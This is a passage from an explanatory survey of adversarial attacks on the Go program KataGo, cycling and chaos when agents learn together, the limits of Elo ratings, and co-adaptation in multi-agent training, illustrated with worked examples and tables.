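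More search helps. A Go expert on the team identified KataGo's last chance to win in each of ten lost games. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits, but it found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000. However, the adversary had learned to adapt to deeper search. Against opponents with 10 million visits, its captures came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance, compared with 6.4 for an earlier version playing against 1,600 visits. The team also tested KataGo with 1 billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with 1 million, and it still chose a losing move in all five. Ten million visits already take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical repair.

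### Amateurs beat the adversary, and people can copy it

The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and in more than 2,300 public games on the KGS Go server it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats any novice. Some researchers had expected such non-transitivity to fade among highly skilled players, but this cycle includes a program far stronger than any human.

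Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given that handicap would almost certainly beat anyone. The attack is evidently a strategy that a person can understand, not just a sequence of moves that happens to beat one network.

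The attack also works on other programs. The adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, even though it had trained only against KataGo and its search still predicted KataGo's replies. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. People using the cyclic attack have since beaten both, as well as Sai and FineArt.

### Training on hand-made positions

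KataGo's developer, David Wu, began trying to fix the weakness in December 2022. He wrote out positions containing rings of stones, and KataGo started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from them, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won about 6 percent of games against KataGo without search, and none of 50 games when KataGo used 32 search visits per move. But after 1,155 more GPU-days of training against the repaired networks, the adversary won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

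In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed this contest for another year and tested two other defences. Their first new cyclic adversary won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's network of December 2023. Wu added positions from its games to the training data, and by May 2024 its win rate had fallen to 3 percent. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring. It beat the May 2024 network in 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. Pelrine copied this strategy too, and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

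Researchers also found a weakness in KataGo that doesn't involve rings, which they call the gift attack. Go forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary arranges its stones so that KataGo makes a pointless move that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would then need to capture one stone back, but this rule forbids it. The exchange revives a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden by the rule.

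The gift adversary, trained with 6 percent as much compute as its victim, won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Its success fell sharply above about 1,000 visits, and Pelrine could repeat the attack only against KataGo without search. After Wu added gift positions to the training data, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

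Training a Go program on hand-made positions works well against attacks it has already seen, but much less well against new ones, even when they rely on the same basic trick.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next tried to automate the search for new attacks. In iterated adversarial training, the defender learns to beat the current adversary, the adversary then trains against the improved defender, and the process repeats. They ran nine rounds, starting with the KataGo network and the cyclic adversary from Wang and colleagues' experiments. The defender played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

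In each round, the defender soon won more than 95 percent of games at 256 visits against its current adversary, and it could also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. It became slightly weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66 percent of games to the original KataGo network with equal search, but was still clearly superhuman.

The final defender still lost to new adversaries. The last adversary in the series won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. Because that adversary had developed alongside the defender, the researchers also trained one that had never played the intermediate versions. It was trained with less than 5 percent of the compute used for the defender, and it won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. A second new adversary won 91 percent at 512 visits and 5 percent at 4,096.

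All these adversaries captured rings, which varied in size, position and the shape of the group inside. A person who knew how to stop one version would almost certainly know how to stop them all, but the defending program had to learn to stop each one more or less separately.

### Changing the network

Because the cyclic attack works on so many programs, a shared design feature may be responsible. The programs whose designs are public all used convolutional networks, which process the board by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring points. Wu suggested that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe that fails on larger groups.

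Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. But an adversary adapted from the original cyclic one beat the program in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits, where they estimate it is superhuman. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against a convolutional network, won 2.5 percent of games against the program at 512 visits.

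Adapting the adversary for this attack took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer program, and the adversary had already received more than 2,000 GPU-days of training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the minimum compute needed to beat a transformer, but it shows that a Go program can have this weakness without using convolution.

The transformer had only 16 layers, and a deeper one might do better. But lack of depth does not seem to be the main problem, because the attack still worked on a 13 by 13 board, where a shallow network should have less trouble. On an 11 by 11 board, the researchers built a position with a ring in which Black was winning, but at 512 visits the program gave White a 79.9 percent chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate fell to 1.7 percent, which was about right. Other researchers had found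 that a hybrid of the two network types was more robust than a similar convolutional network, though still vulnerable to some cyclic positions.

### What self-play fails to teach

With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely cause. KataGo trains only against an opponent with the same strength and tendencies, so some kinds of position rarely come up. Large rings are normally rare, and a network that has seen few of them may evaluate them using rules that suit ordinary groups.

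One of the transformer's losses to a professional supports this account. Ryan Li won with the "Flying Dagger", a notoriously difficult opening sequence. Early versions of KataGo also played that opening badly until Wu added positions from it to the training data. The transformer program had trained without those positions and apparently developed the same weakness. When Li agreed to avoid the opening, the program won.

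A lack of examples can't be the whole explanation, because the defender in the nine-round experiment played many games against cyclic attacks without learning a general rule from them, and still failed against new variants. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that the fault lies with deep learning more broadly. To tell whether self-play is responsible, someone would have to attack an equally strong Go program trained without it.

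Self-play may also reinforce a network's errors, as Manheim suggests. Suppose KataGo builds a ring that its opponent could capture. If the opponent is a copy that misjudges rings in the same way, the ring survives and KataGo may go on to win. That win then trains the network to rate the position as good. Nobody can measure how often this happens in full-sized Go, because no program can determine with certainty who is winning.

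It is possible to check in smaller games. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained programs with KataGo's basic method, which comes from an earlier program called AlphaZero, on two games for which exact solvers exist. One was Connect Four. The other was Chomp, in which players take turns removing a square from a grid along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. The researchers compared each move in 60 self-play games per board with the solver's best moves:

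| Game | Moves that matched the solver | Games without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 |

In Connect Four, the games contained 814 positions that were lost for the player about to move, assuming perfect play. That player won anyway in 117 of them, or 14 percent, because the opponent made a mistake. On the two Chomp boards, the figures were 3 and 4 percent. The argument about rings requires misleading results like these, but the count leaves out the opposite error, in which a player loses from a winning position.

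Kong and colleagues then added the solver's best moves to the training signal. On the larger Chomp board, the program played all 60 games perfectly, but when games started from random positions, it found a best move in only 29 of 35. It was less reliable in positions that good play doesn't reach, which resembles KataGo's trouble with positions that self-play seldom reaches. In Connect Four, the share of moves that matched the solver's rose to 84.9 percent, but the share of lost positions that ended in a win also rose, to 17 percent, so the improvement didn't come from more accurate game results. The experiments used three training runs for each setting, and Kong and colleagues warn against generalizing beyond these two games. The results make it plausible that self-play also reinforces its own errors in Go, but they don't show that this is why KataGo misjudges rings.

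A reader commenting on *Beyond the Board*, the Go team's summary of the later experiments, suggested a simpler explanation for the gift attack and one of the attacks on the nine-round defender. Both may push the disaster just far enough ahead that the network doesn't detect it. That would fit with both attacks becoming less effective as KataGo searches more. It fits the large-ring attack less well, since that attack still won most of its games at 65,536 visits.

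### Whether attacks have become more expensive

The main results for cyclic attacks on KataGo and its descendants, with compute shares as estimated by Tseng and colleagues, are:

| Victim | Visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
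| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Final nine-round defender | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Final nine-round defender | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

(The share for June 2022 is lower than Wang and colleagues' 14 percent because the later paper puts KataGo's own training cost higher.)

The repairs have helped, since no adversary has matched the original 97 percent win rate against a repaired network at 4,096 visits. But KataGo did not become steadily harder to beat. The May 2024 network had received more training on cyclic positions than the December 2023 network, yet it lost more often, and to an adversary that took less compute to train. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the adversary for the December network had settled by chance on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. If so, its 27 percent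 win rate at 65,536 visits was partly due to bad luck. The large-ring adversary, which had not trained against the December network, won 35 percent of its games against it at the same setting.

A new attack on KataGo takes little compute if the attacker can start from an existing adversary. The compute shares include training that each adversary inherited from earlier ones. The large-ring adversary took 3,671 GPU-days of training in total, but only 293 of them went into adapting it to the May 2024 network.

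The nine-round defender was harder for new adversaries to beat, but only when it searched deeply. The first new adversary won more than 60 percent of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended KataGo. After 1,401 GPU-days it had stopped improving and still won almost no games at 4,096 visits. Further training might still have worked, because the original adversary had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

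Over the nine rounds, training adversaries to find attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 needed to train the defender against them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that training against a large and varied enough set of attacks might fully protect a Go program, but that researchers would first need a way to produce those attacks with less computation.

The May 2024 network is the newest version of KataGo in these tests. KataGo began releasing stronger networks with a larger design that same month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because they would have had to adapt their software. No one appears to have published a test of a 2025 or 2026 network against newly trained adversaries, so the evidence on KataGo's robustness dates from 2024. Later training may well have stopped the known attacks, as it did before, but each earlier repair that researchers tested with a newly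 trained adversary proved incomplete.

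## Why agents that learn at the same time go round in circles

In the attacks on the robots and on KataGo, the victim did not learn while the attacker trained. In ordinary competitive training every agent keeps learning, so a best response to an opponent can be out of date soon after an agent learns it.

The problem appears even in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Player 1 starts by always choosing rock and Player 2 by always choosing paper, and they take turns switching to the best response to the other's current move. Player 1 switches to scissors, Player 2 to rock, Player 1 to paper, Player 2 to scissors, Player 1 to rock and Player 2 to paper. Each switch turns a certain loss into a certain win. But after six switches both players are back where they started, and every policy they played had the maximum exploitability of 1.

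Both players are naive learners, meaning each improves its own reward as if the other were a fixed part of the environment. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms behave this way when developers apply them unchanged to several agents.

### Why small steps don't help

Training changes a neural network's probabilities a little at a time, rather than switching it abruptly from always playing rock to always playing scissors. One might therefore hope that two such learners would settle on a balanced mix of rock, paper and scissors.

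Agents that learn at the same time can go round in circles even in matching pennies, a game with only two moves. Two players, the matcher and the mismatcher, each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a point from the mismatcher if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Let $x$ be the matcher's probability of showing heads minus its probability of showing tails, and let $y$ be the same difference for the mismatcher. The matcher's average payoff is then $xy$, and the mismatcher's is $-xy$. At the equilibrium, $x=y=0$, both players show each side half the time. The matcher's exploitability is $|x|$, because an opponent that always shows the side the matcher shows less often wins that much per game on average.

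Suppose each player repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff. The slope of $xy$ is $y$ for the matcher, and the slope of $-xy$ is $-x$ for the mismatcher. With a step size of $h$, the updates are

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+h\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-h\,x_t.$$

Squaring both and adding gives the squared distance from the equilibrium. The terms in $x_ty_t$ cancel, which leaves

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+h^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

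Each step therefore takes the pair further from the equilibrium. At $h=0.1$ the squared distance grows by 1 percent per step. After 100 steps it has grown by a factor of $1.01^{100}$, or 2.70, so the distance itself has grown by about 64 percent. The players also go round the equilibrium about once every 63 steps. If the matcher starts at $x=0.3$ and the mismatcher at $y=0$, the matcher is showing heads every time by the 250th step.

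Smaller steps slow the outward drift. At $h=0.01$ the players need 1,000 steps to cover the same ground, and the distance rises by only 5 percent. But the factor $1+h^2$ is never below 1, so no schedule of shrinking steps can bring the players closer to equilibrium than they began. In the limit of continuous time, the updates become $dx/dt=y$ and $dy/dt=-x$, and

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2+y^2)=2xy-2xy=0.$$

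The distance now stays constant, and the players move round a circle for ever. The step size caused the drift, but the players circle because of the game itself. When the matcher favours heads, the mismatcher shifts towards tails. The matcher then follows it to tails, so the mismatcher has to turn back towards heads.

Taking turns doesn't stop the circling either. If the mismatcher responds to the matcher's new policy instead of its old one, the quantity $x^2+y^2+hxy$ stays constant. The players then go round a closed loop without drifting outwards, but they still never reach the middle.

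### Recurrence, divergence and chaos

Steps along a slope are only one way to learn. In another standard rule, multiplicative weights, a player keeps a running total $W_j$ of what each move $j$ would have earned in every round so far, and plays move $j$ with probability

$$p_j=\frac{e^{hW_j}}{\sum_k e^{hW_k}}.$$

Moves that would have done well become more likely, and $h$ again sets how fast the policy changes. The rule is attractive because it keeps a player's regret low whatever the opponent does. Regret is how much more the player would have earned per round by using the best single policy in hindsight.

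Multiplicative weights belongs to a family of rules called follow the regularized leader, which also includes a form of gradient ascent. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied this family in continuous time. They proved that if a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that gives every move some probability, play from almost any starting point returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. This holds even if the two players use different rules from the family.

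The proof tracks the differences between the moves' running totals. A region of starting points keeps the same volume as learning proceeds, so it can't shrink towards a single point. Another quantity, the counterpart of $x^2+y^2$ in matching pennies, stays constant, so the differences can't grow without limit. Given these two facts, a theorem that Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 guarantees the return.

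Mertikopoulos and colleagues found that when a game has no equilibrium that uses every move, the players gradually abandon the moves that no equilibrium uses and keep circling among the rest. They settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each player makes one fixed choice.

Computers learn in steps, which makes matters worse here too. In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved that when an equilibrium uses every move, players who update by multiplicative weights move away from it and towards the boundary, where some moves have almost no probability. This holds even if the players use different or decreasing step sizes. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) extends the result to players who draw a move at random each round and learn from those draws.

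The path can also be chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference in starting point grows exponentially until play can't be forecast. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two learners in a version of rock-paper-scissors where one player gains a small amount $\epsilon$ from a tie and the other loses the same amount. They give the example of two broadcasters who both show sport in the same time slot, when the audience may still prefer one company's coverage. With $\epsilon=0$ the learners followed regular loops. With $\epsilon=0.25$, three of the five starting points they report led to chaos, and with $\epsilon=0.5$, four did. In the most chaotic run at $\epsilon=0.25$, the gap between paths from neighbouring starting points doubled about every 14 units of time. Regular and chaotic paths lay so close together that nobody could tell in advance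 which kind a given starting point would produce.

Those simulations used continuous time and needed an uneven tie to produce chaos. Cheung and Piliouras (2019) proved in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* that the running totals of multiplicative weights with a fixed step size $h$ are chaotic in zero-sum games generally, including matching pennies. A small gap between two nearby starts doubles in a number of steps at most proportional to $1/h^2$. The gap grows the same way in the gradient example, doubling in about 139 steps at $h=0.1$ and about 13,900 at $h=0.01$.

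*Coupled Replicator Equations*, a follow-up to the rock-paper-scissors simulations, found that learners can still fall into repeating cycles or chaos when they gradually forget old experience.

These results concern small games in which a player knows what each of its moves would have earned. The theorems don't apply directly to an agent with a neural network, because it learns only from the games it plays, and a change to the network alters its behaviour in many situations at once. But the theorems do show that cycling can occur even in simple games with exact payoffs, so neural networks and noisy data aren't its only causes.

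### A good average and a bad latest policy

Only the average of all the policies a player has used converges to equilibrium, although researchers have often described these same learning rules as converging. In the six-switch cycle of rock-paper-scissors, for instance, each player uses each move a third of the time, which is exactly the equilibrium.

The general argument takes three lines. Write $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the two players' average policies, $u$ for the first player's payoff and $\bar u$ for its average payoff during learning. If each player's regret is at most $\delta$, then

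$$\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\bar u\le\delta,\qquad \bar u-\min_y u(\bar x,y)\le\delta,$$

and adding the two gives

$$\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\min_y u(\bar x,y)\le 2\delta.$$

The left-hand side is the sum of the two average policies' exploitabilities, because the value of the game cancels out. Low regret therefore makes the averages hard to exploit. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that, in continuous time, regret falls at least as fast as a constant divided by elapsed time. With a fixed step size, regret may level off slightly above zero, in which case the averages only come close to equilibrium.

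Developers normally save and deploy the latest policy, and none of this stops that policy from being exploitable. When the matcher circles the equilibrium in continuous time at a distance of 0.3, its average policy over a full circle has an exploitability of 0. If training stops at a random moment, its latest policy has an exploitability of 0.19 on average and 0.3 at worst, and more training doesn't reduce either figure. Cheung and Piliouras compare this to two political parties whose positions are moderate on average but swing between extremes.

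Sato and colleagues note that their learners earned the equilibrium payoff on average in the long run, but that their payoffs on single steps varied more than at equilibrium. A player that dislikes risk would therefore rather play the equilibrium.

A developer can deploy the average policy by keeping every past version and drawing one at random before each game. That takes a lot of storage, and the method fails if an opponent can work out which version was drawn, for example by playing it several times in a row. Averaging the networks' weights is no substitute, because the resulting network needn't behave like the average of the originals. Some learning rules avoid the difficulty by making the latest policy itself converge. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) analyses one of them, an "optimistic" version of multiplicative weights.

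### Splitting a win table into ranking and cycles

How much cycling matters depends on the game. If better players always beat worse ones, an agent that beats its last version has improved. In rock-paper-scissors no move is better than the others overall, so an agent can beat its last version without improving. Most games lie in between. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proved that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game splits into a ranking part and a cyclic part.

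Let $\phi(v,w)$ be agent $v$'s advantage over agent $w$, such as its win rate minus 50 percentage points. Give each agent a rating $f(v)$ equal to its average advantage over the whole population, counting 0 against itself. Then

$$\phi(v,w)=\underbrace{f(v)-f(w)}_{\text{ranking part}}+\underbrace{c(v,w)}_{\text{cyclic part}},$$

where $c$ is whatever the ratings leave unexplained. Each agent's cyclic advantages average to zero, so what it gains against some opponents it loses against others.

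For example, suppose agent A beats B in 90 percent of games, B beats C in 90 percent, and C beats A in 60 percent. A's advantages are 0 against itself, +40 against B and −10 against C, which average to a rating of +10. B's rating is 0 and C's is −10. The table shows the split in percentage points and the predictions from Elo ratings, the usual way of ranking players in chess and Go.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Ranking part | Cyclic part | Elo's prediction |
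|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 90% | +10 | +30 | 60% |
| B against C | 90% | +10 | +30 | 60% |
| A against C | 40% | +20 | −30 | 70% |

Elo gives player $i$ a single number $r_i$ and predicts that it beats player $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}.$$

After each game, a player's rating rises if it did better than predicted and falls if it did worse. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proved in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that ratings stop changing on average only when every player's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. If all pairs play equally often, Elo can reproduce only these totals. In this example the ratings come out about 72 points apart. Elo then predicts almost exactly what the ranking part alone would, so it makes A a clear favourite over C, even though A usually loses to C. Rock, paper and scissors would all get the same rating, and Elo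 would predict an even match between any two of them.

A real case comes from programs that DeepMind tested while developing AlphaGo, its first champion Go program. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to the results of seven versions of AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. Three of the eight formed a cycle:

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network against AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% |
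| AlphaGo with policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| AlphaGo with value network against Zen | 40% | 58% |

Elo gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended rating, which adds two numbers per program to describe its style, gave the right favourite in all three. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because a close fit isn't surprising when 24 numbers (three for each of eight programs) describe at most 28 pairings.

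The split has two limitations as a way to judge training. First, the ratings depend on which agents are in the population. Adding an exact copy of C to the example raises B's rating from 0 to 10 and lowers A's from 10 to 5, so B becomes the top agent although no agent has learned anything. During training, the population consists of whatever versions the process happened to produce.

A game can have a cyclic part without containing a cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a family of games with three players in which the best player narrowly beats both the others and the runner-up easily beats the weakest. If the best player wins 55 percent of the time against each opponent and the runner-up beats the weakest 95 percent of the time, the runner-up wins more in total, so Elo ranks it first. These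 games have no cycle, but the split of Balduzzi and colleagues still assigns them a cyclic part, because it treats whatever differences between ratings can't explain as cyclic.

### Whether cycles shrink as players improve

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that in the games people enjoy playing, the cyclic part fades among strong players. If they are right, trainers can worry about it less as their agents get better. They picture such a game as a spinning top, where height is skill and the width at each height is the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everybody. It is wide in the middle because there are many styles at that level, each of which does well against some and badly against others.

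Part of their case is a proof that the cycles can be very long. It uses Go strategies that identify themselves through their first moves. Each player places stones only on its own half of the board, in an order that encodes its identity number. The players then look up which of them is supposed to win, and the loser resigns. Each half has 180 usable points, enough to encode at least 1,000 bits. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. The same argument gives tic-tac-toe a cycle of 47 strategies. Nobody would train such absurd strategies on purpose, and the proof gives little indication of how often training runs into long cycles.

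Czarnecki and colleagues based the shape of the top on experiments with nine games: small versions of Hex, Go and Quoridor, two kinds of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For every game except StarCraft II, they generated about 1,000 agents, including some that tried to lose, by varying how deeply a search program looked ahead and which random choices it made. They then computed an equilibrium among all the agents, set aside those it used as the top layer, and repeated this with the remaining agents until none were left. A large layer means many agents of similar strength are needed to cover one another's weaknesses. In all nine games, the largest layers were in the middle. In simulated training on these agents, small populations went round in circles, while large enough ones nearly always reached the best strategies.

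*JiangJun* (2023) examined more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from an online platform, and also found the strongest non-transitivity in the middle of the rating range.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the spinning-top shape. The experiments with Go used only 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards. The StarCraft II agents all came from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for that game, where each new agent learned to beat earlier ones. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that this made the earliest agents look as if they had been built to lose, which helped to produce the narrow bottom of the spinning top. Uneven sampling can also distort the shape, because a layer can't contain more strategies than were sampled at that level. The same problem applies to human games if most players have middling ratings.

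The pattern also fails in some games. In Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide their troops between several battlefields, the layers keep growing as skill rises, because a strong player has to place troops unpredictably. Kuhn poker, a miniature poker game with a three-card deck, behaved similarly. Czarnecki and colleagues reply that researchers invented such games for study, not enjoyment. That fairly describes Blotto, but poker itself is popular. Eight of the nine games that fit the pattern also have no hidden information, so the claim may be better supported for board games than for games of bluffing.

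The most direct challenge comes from a cycle in which an adversary beats KataGo, a novice beats the adversary, and KataGo beats the novice. Under the same procedure, the equilibrium among the three would use all of them, so the novice would end up in the top layer with KataGo. Comparing search programs of varying depth would not have revealed this, because nobody had trained any of them to find a particular opponent's weakness.

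The spinning top hypothesis could still be right, because KataGo, though superhuman, may be far from perfect play, which is where the narrow tip lies. But the hypothesis would then be much less reassuring to trainers, since an agent better than every human could still be caught in the cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warned that a learning algorithm trained only to beat certain opponents may find a very weak strategy that beats them, and that cycles may therefore trouble algorithms more than people.

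### Forgetting how to beat old opponents

Developers usually notice cycling when a new version of an agent loses to an older one. A simple model shows how this can happen even though each version beats the one before it.

In what Balduzzi and colleagues call the disc game, an agent is a point $(v_1,v_2)$ on a disc, and its advantage over another agent $(w_1,w_2)$ is

$$\phi(v,w)=v_1w_2-v_2w_1.$$

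The game is purely cyclic. An agent that trains by small steps against a copy of itself follows the slope of $\phi$, and its update is

$$v_1\leftarrow v_1+h\,v_2,\qquad v_2\leftarrow v_2-h\,v_1.$$

This is the same rule as in matching pennies, with a single agent's two numbers in place of the two players. The agent is travelling round the disc, but each round of training looks like progress because the new version's advantage over the old one, $h(v_1^2+v_2^2)$, is always positive.

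Suppose it has reached the edge of a disc with a radius of $\sqrt2$ and takes 63 versions to go round once. If the win rate is $1/(1+e^{-\phi})$, as in the version of the disc game that Bertrand and colleagues use, the latest version's results against its predecessors are:

| Opponent | Latest version's win rate |
|---|---|
| Previous version | 55% |
| 16 versions ago | 88% |
| 31 versions ago | 53% |
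| 47 versions ago | 12% |
| 63 versions ago | 50% |

A developer who compared each version only with its predecessor would record a gain of about 35 Elo points every time. These gains would add up to 2,200 points per circuit, even though the agent ended each circuit exactly where it began. Comparing each version with the one from 16 rounds earlier would be even more misleading. The developer would find the problem only by testing against much older versions.

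In the disc game an agent can't avoid this, since every win against one opponent comes with a matching loss to another. A large network in a richer game may be able to beat both its old and its new opponents, but ordinary self-play stops rewarding it for beating an opponent once that opponent drops out of training. Later updates can then overwrite what the network learned about beating it.

The robot runner that retrained only against its adversary lost its skill against the normal blocker in this way. Bertrand and colleagues report that AlphaStar's developers found that self-play "is more forgetful" in StarCraft II, and tried to avoid cycles by having agents play against all previous ones. OpenAI Five also played training games against its older versions to avoid cycles.

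Earlier agents from a self-play run seem to keep some of the abilities that the final agent loses. Balduzzi and colleagues compared four training methods on Colonel Blotto with three battlefields, and the final self-play agent did worse than the populations from the other three methods. When they instead evaluated all the agents from the self-play run as a group, self-play did slightly better than two of the other three methods. In a second, smoother game of dividing up resources, keeping the old agents narrowed the gap, but self-play still came last.

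Remembering past opponents doesn't by itself make an agent robust. The KataGo defender from the nine-round experiment hadn't forgotten its earlier adversaries, so it wasn't going round in circles, but it still lost to new ones.

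## Overfitting to training opponents, and training against populations

Even when agents that learn together don't cycle, they may come to depend so much on each other's habits that they play well together but badly with anyone else. Researchers call this co-adaptation. It resembles overfitting in ordinary machine learning, except that the agent fits the quirks of another agent rather than those of a dataset. The usual remedy is to train each agent against a population of opponents.

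### Pairing agents from separate training runs

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to measure co-adaptation. They train the same two agents several times, changing only the random seed. Then they pair player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run and record the two players' combined reward. With three runs, the results might look like this:

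| | Player 2 from run A | Player 2 from run B | Player 2 from run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run A | 30 | 18 | 21 |
| Player 1 from run B | 19 | 33 | 20 |
| Player 1 from run C | 22 | 20 | 27 |

The diagonal holds the pairs that trained together, and their average, $\bar D$, is 30. The other six pairs are strangers, and their average, $\bar O$, is 20. The measure is the share of reward that agents lose by playing with a stranger:

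$$R_-=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}=\frac{30-20}{30}\approx 0.33.$$

Lanctot and colleagues applied it to naive learners in three games on a grid. In laser tag, an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. In gathering, agents collect apples. In pathfind, both agents earn a point when both have reached their destinations.

| Game | Trained together | Strangers | Share lost |
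|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% |

The paper reports 62.5 percent for the middle map, but its average rewards give 61. The strangers had learned the same game with the same algorithm for the same time, so only their training partners differed. The loss is greater on larger maps, where an agent sees less of what the other is doing and has to rely more on what it expects the other to do. Agents lose almost nothing in gathering and pathfind, presumably because they can do well there whatever the other agent does.

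The measure doesn't show which agent is at fault, or whether either is. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each must choose a side. Drivers trained together learn to keep to the same side, left or right, and never crash. If half of all training runs settle on left and half on right, drivers from different runs crash half the time. In laser tag, the target loses no points when tagged, so a lower combined reward means fewer tags in total, not that one agent has become easier to beat.

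### Agents that cook well only with themselves

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested co-adaptation with human partners in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They built a simplified version of Overcooked in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and carry it to a serving counter. Both cooks receive the same reward for each soup either one delivers.

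The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in a small population. They also recorded people playing together, trained a network to imitate them, and trained another agent to cook with this imitation as its partner. The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with people, and training in a population did not solve the problem. The agent trained with the imitation did better with people on average, even though the imitation was mediocre at cooking.

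Carroll and colleagues explain why this matters more in a cooperative game than in a zero-sum one. An equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees at least the game's value, and an opponent's mistakes can only help. A cook that expects a perfect partner has no such guarantee. If it waits at the pot for an onion the other cook never brings, both earn nothing.

How differently the training opponents behave matters more than how many there are. The population failed because its members had learned with one another and could share the same conventions, so training with several of them did little to prepare an agent for a person.

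### Fictitious play

One of the oldest ways to train against more than the latest opponent is fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951. In each round, a player assumes the opponent will choose each action as often as it has in all past rounds, and plays a best response.

Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors both begin with rock and then follow the same rule. If two moves are equally good, each player switches to the one it did not just play. The players therefore always make the same move and have the same record.

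| Rounds played | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Exploitability of the average | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | Paper |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 | Paper |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | 1/3 | Scissors |
| 4 | 1, 2, 1 | 1/4 | Scissors |
| 10 | 4, 3, 3 | 1/10 | Paper |
| 100 | 34, 33, 33 | 1/100 | Paper |

After $n$ rounds the average policy has an exploitability of $1/n$, though exploitability falls more slowly if tied players keep their old move. Only the average is safe to use, because the next move is always a single fixed choice, which an opponent who knew it could beat every time. But because the players respond to the whole record, they continue to take rock into account, while players who respond only to the latest move can stop doing so.

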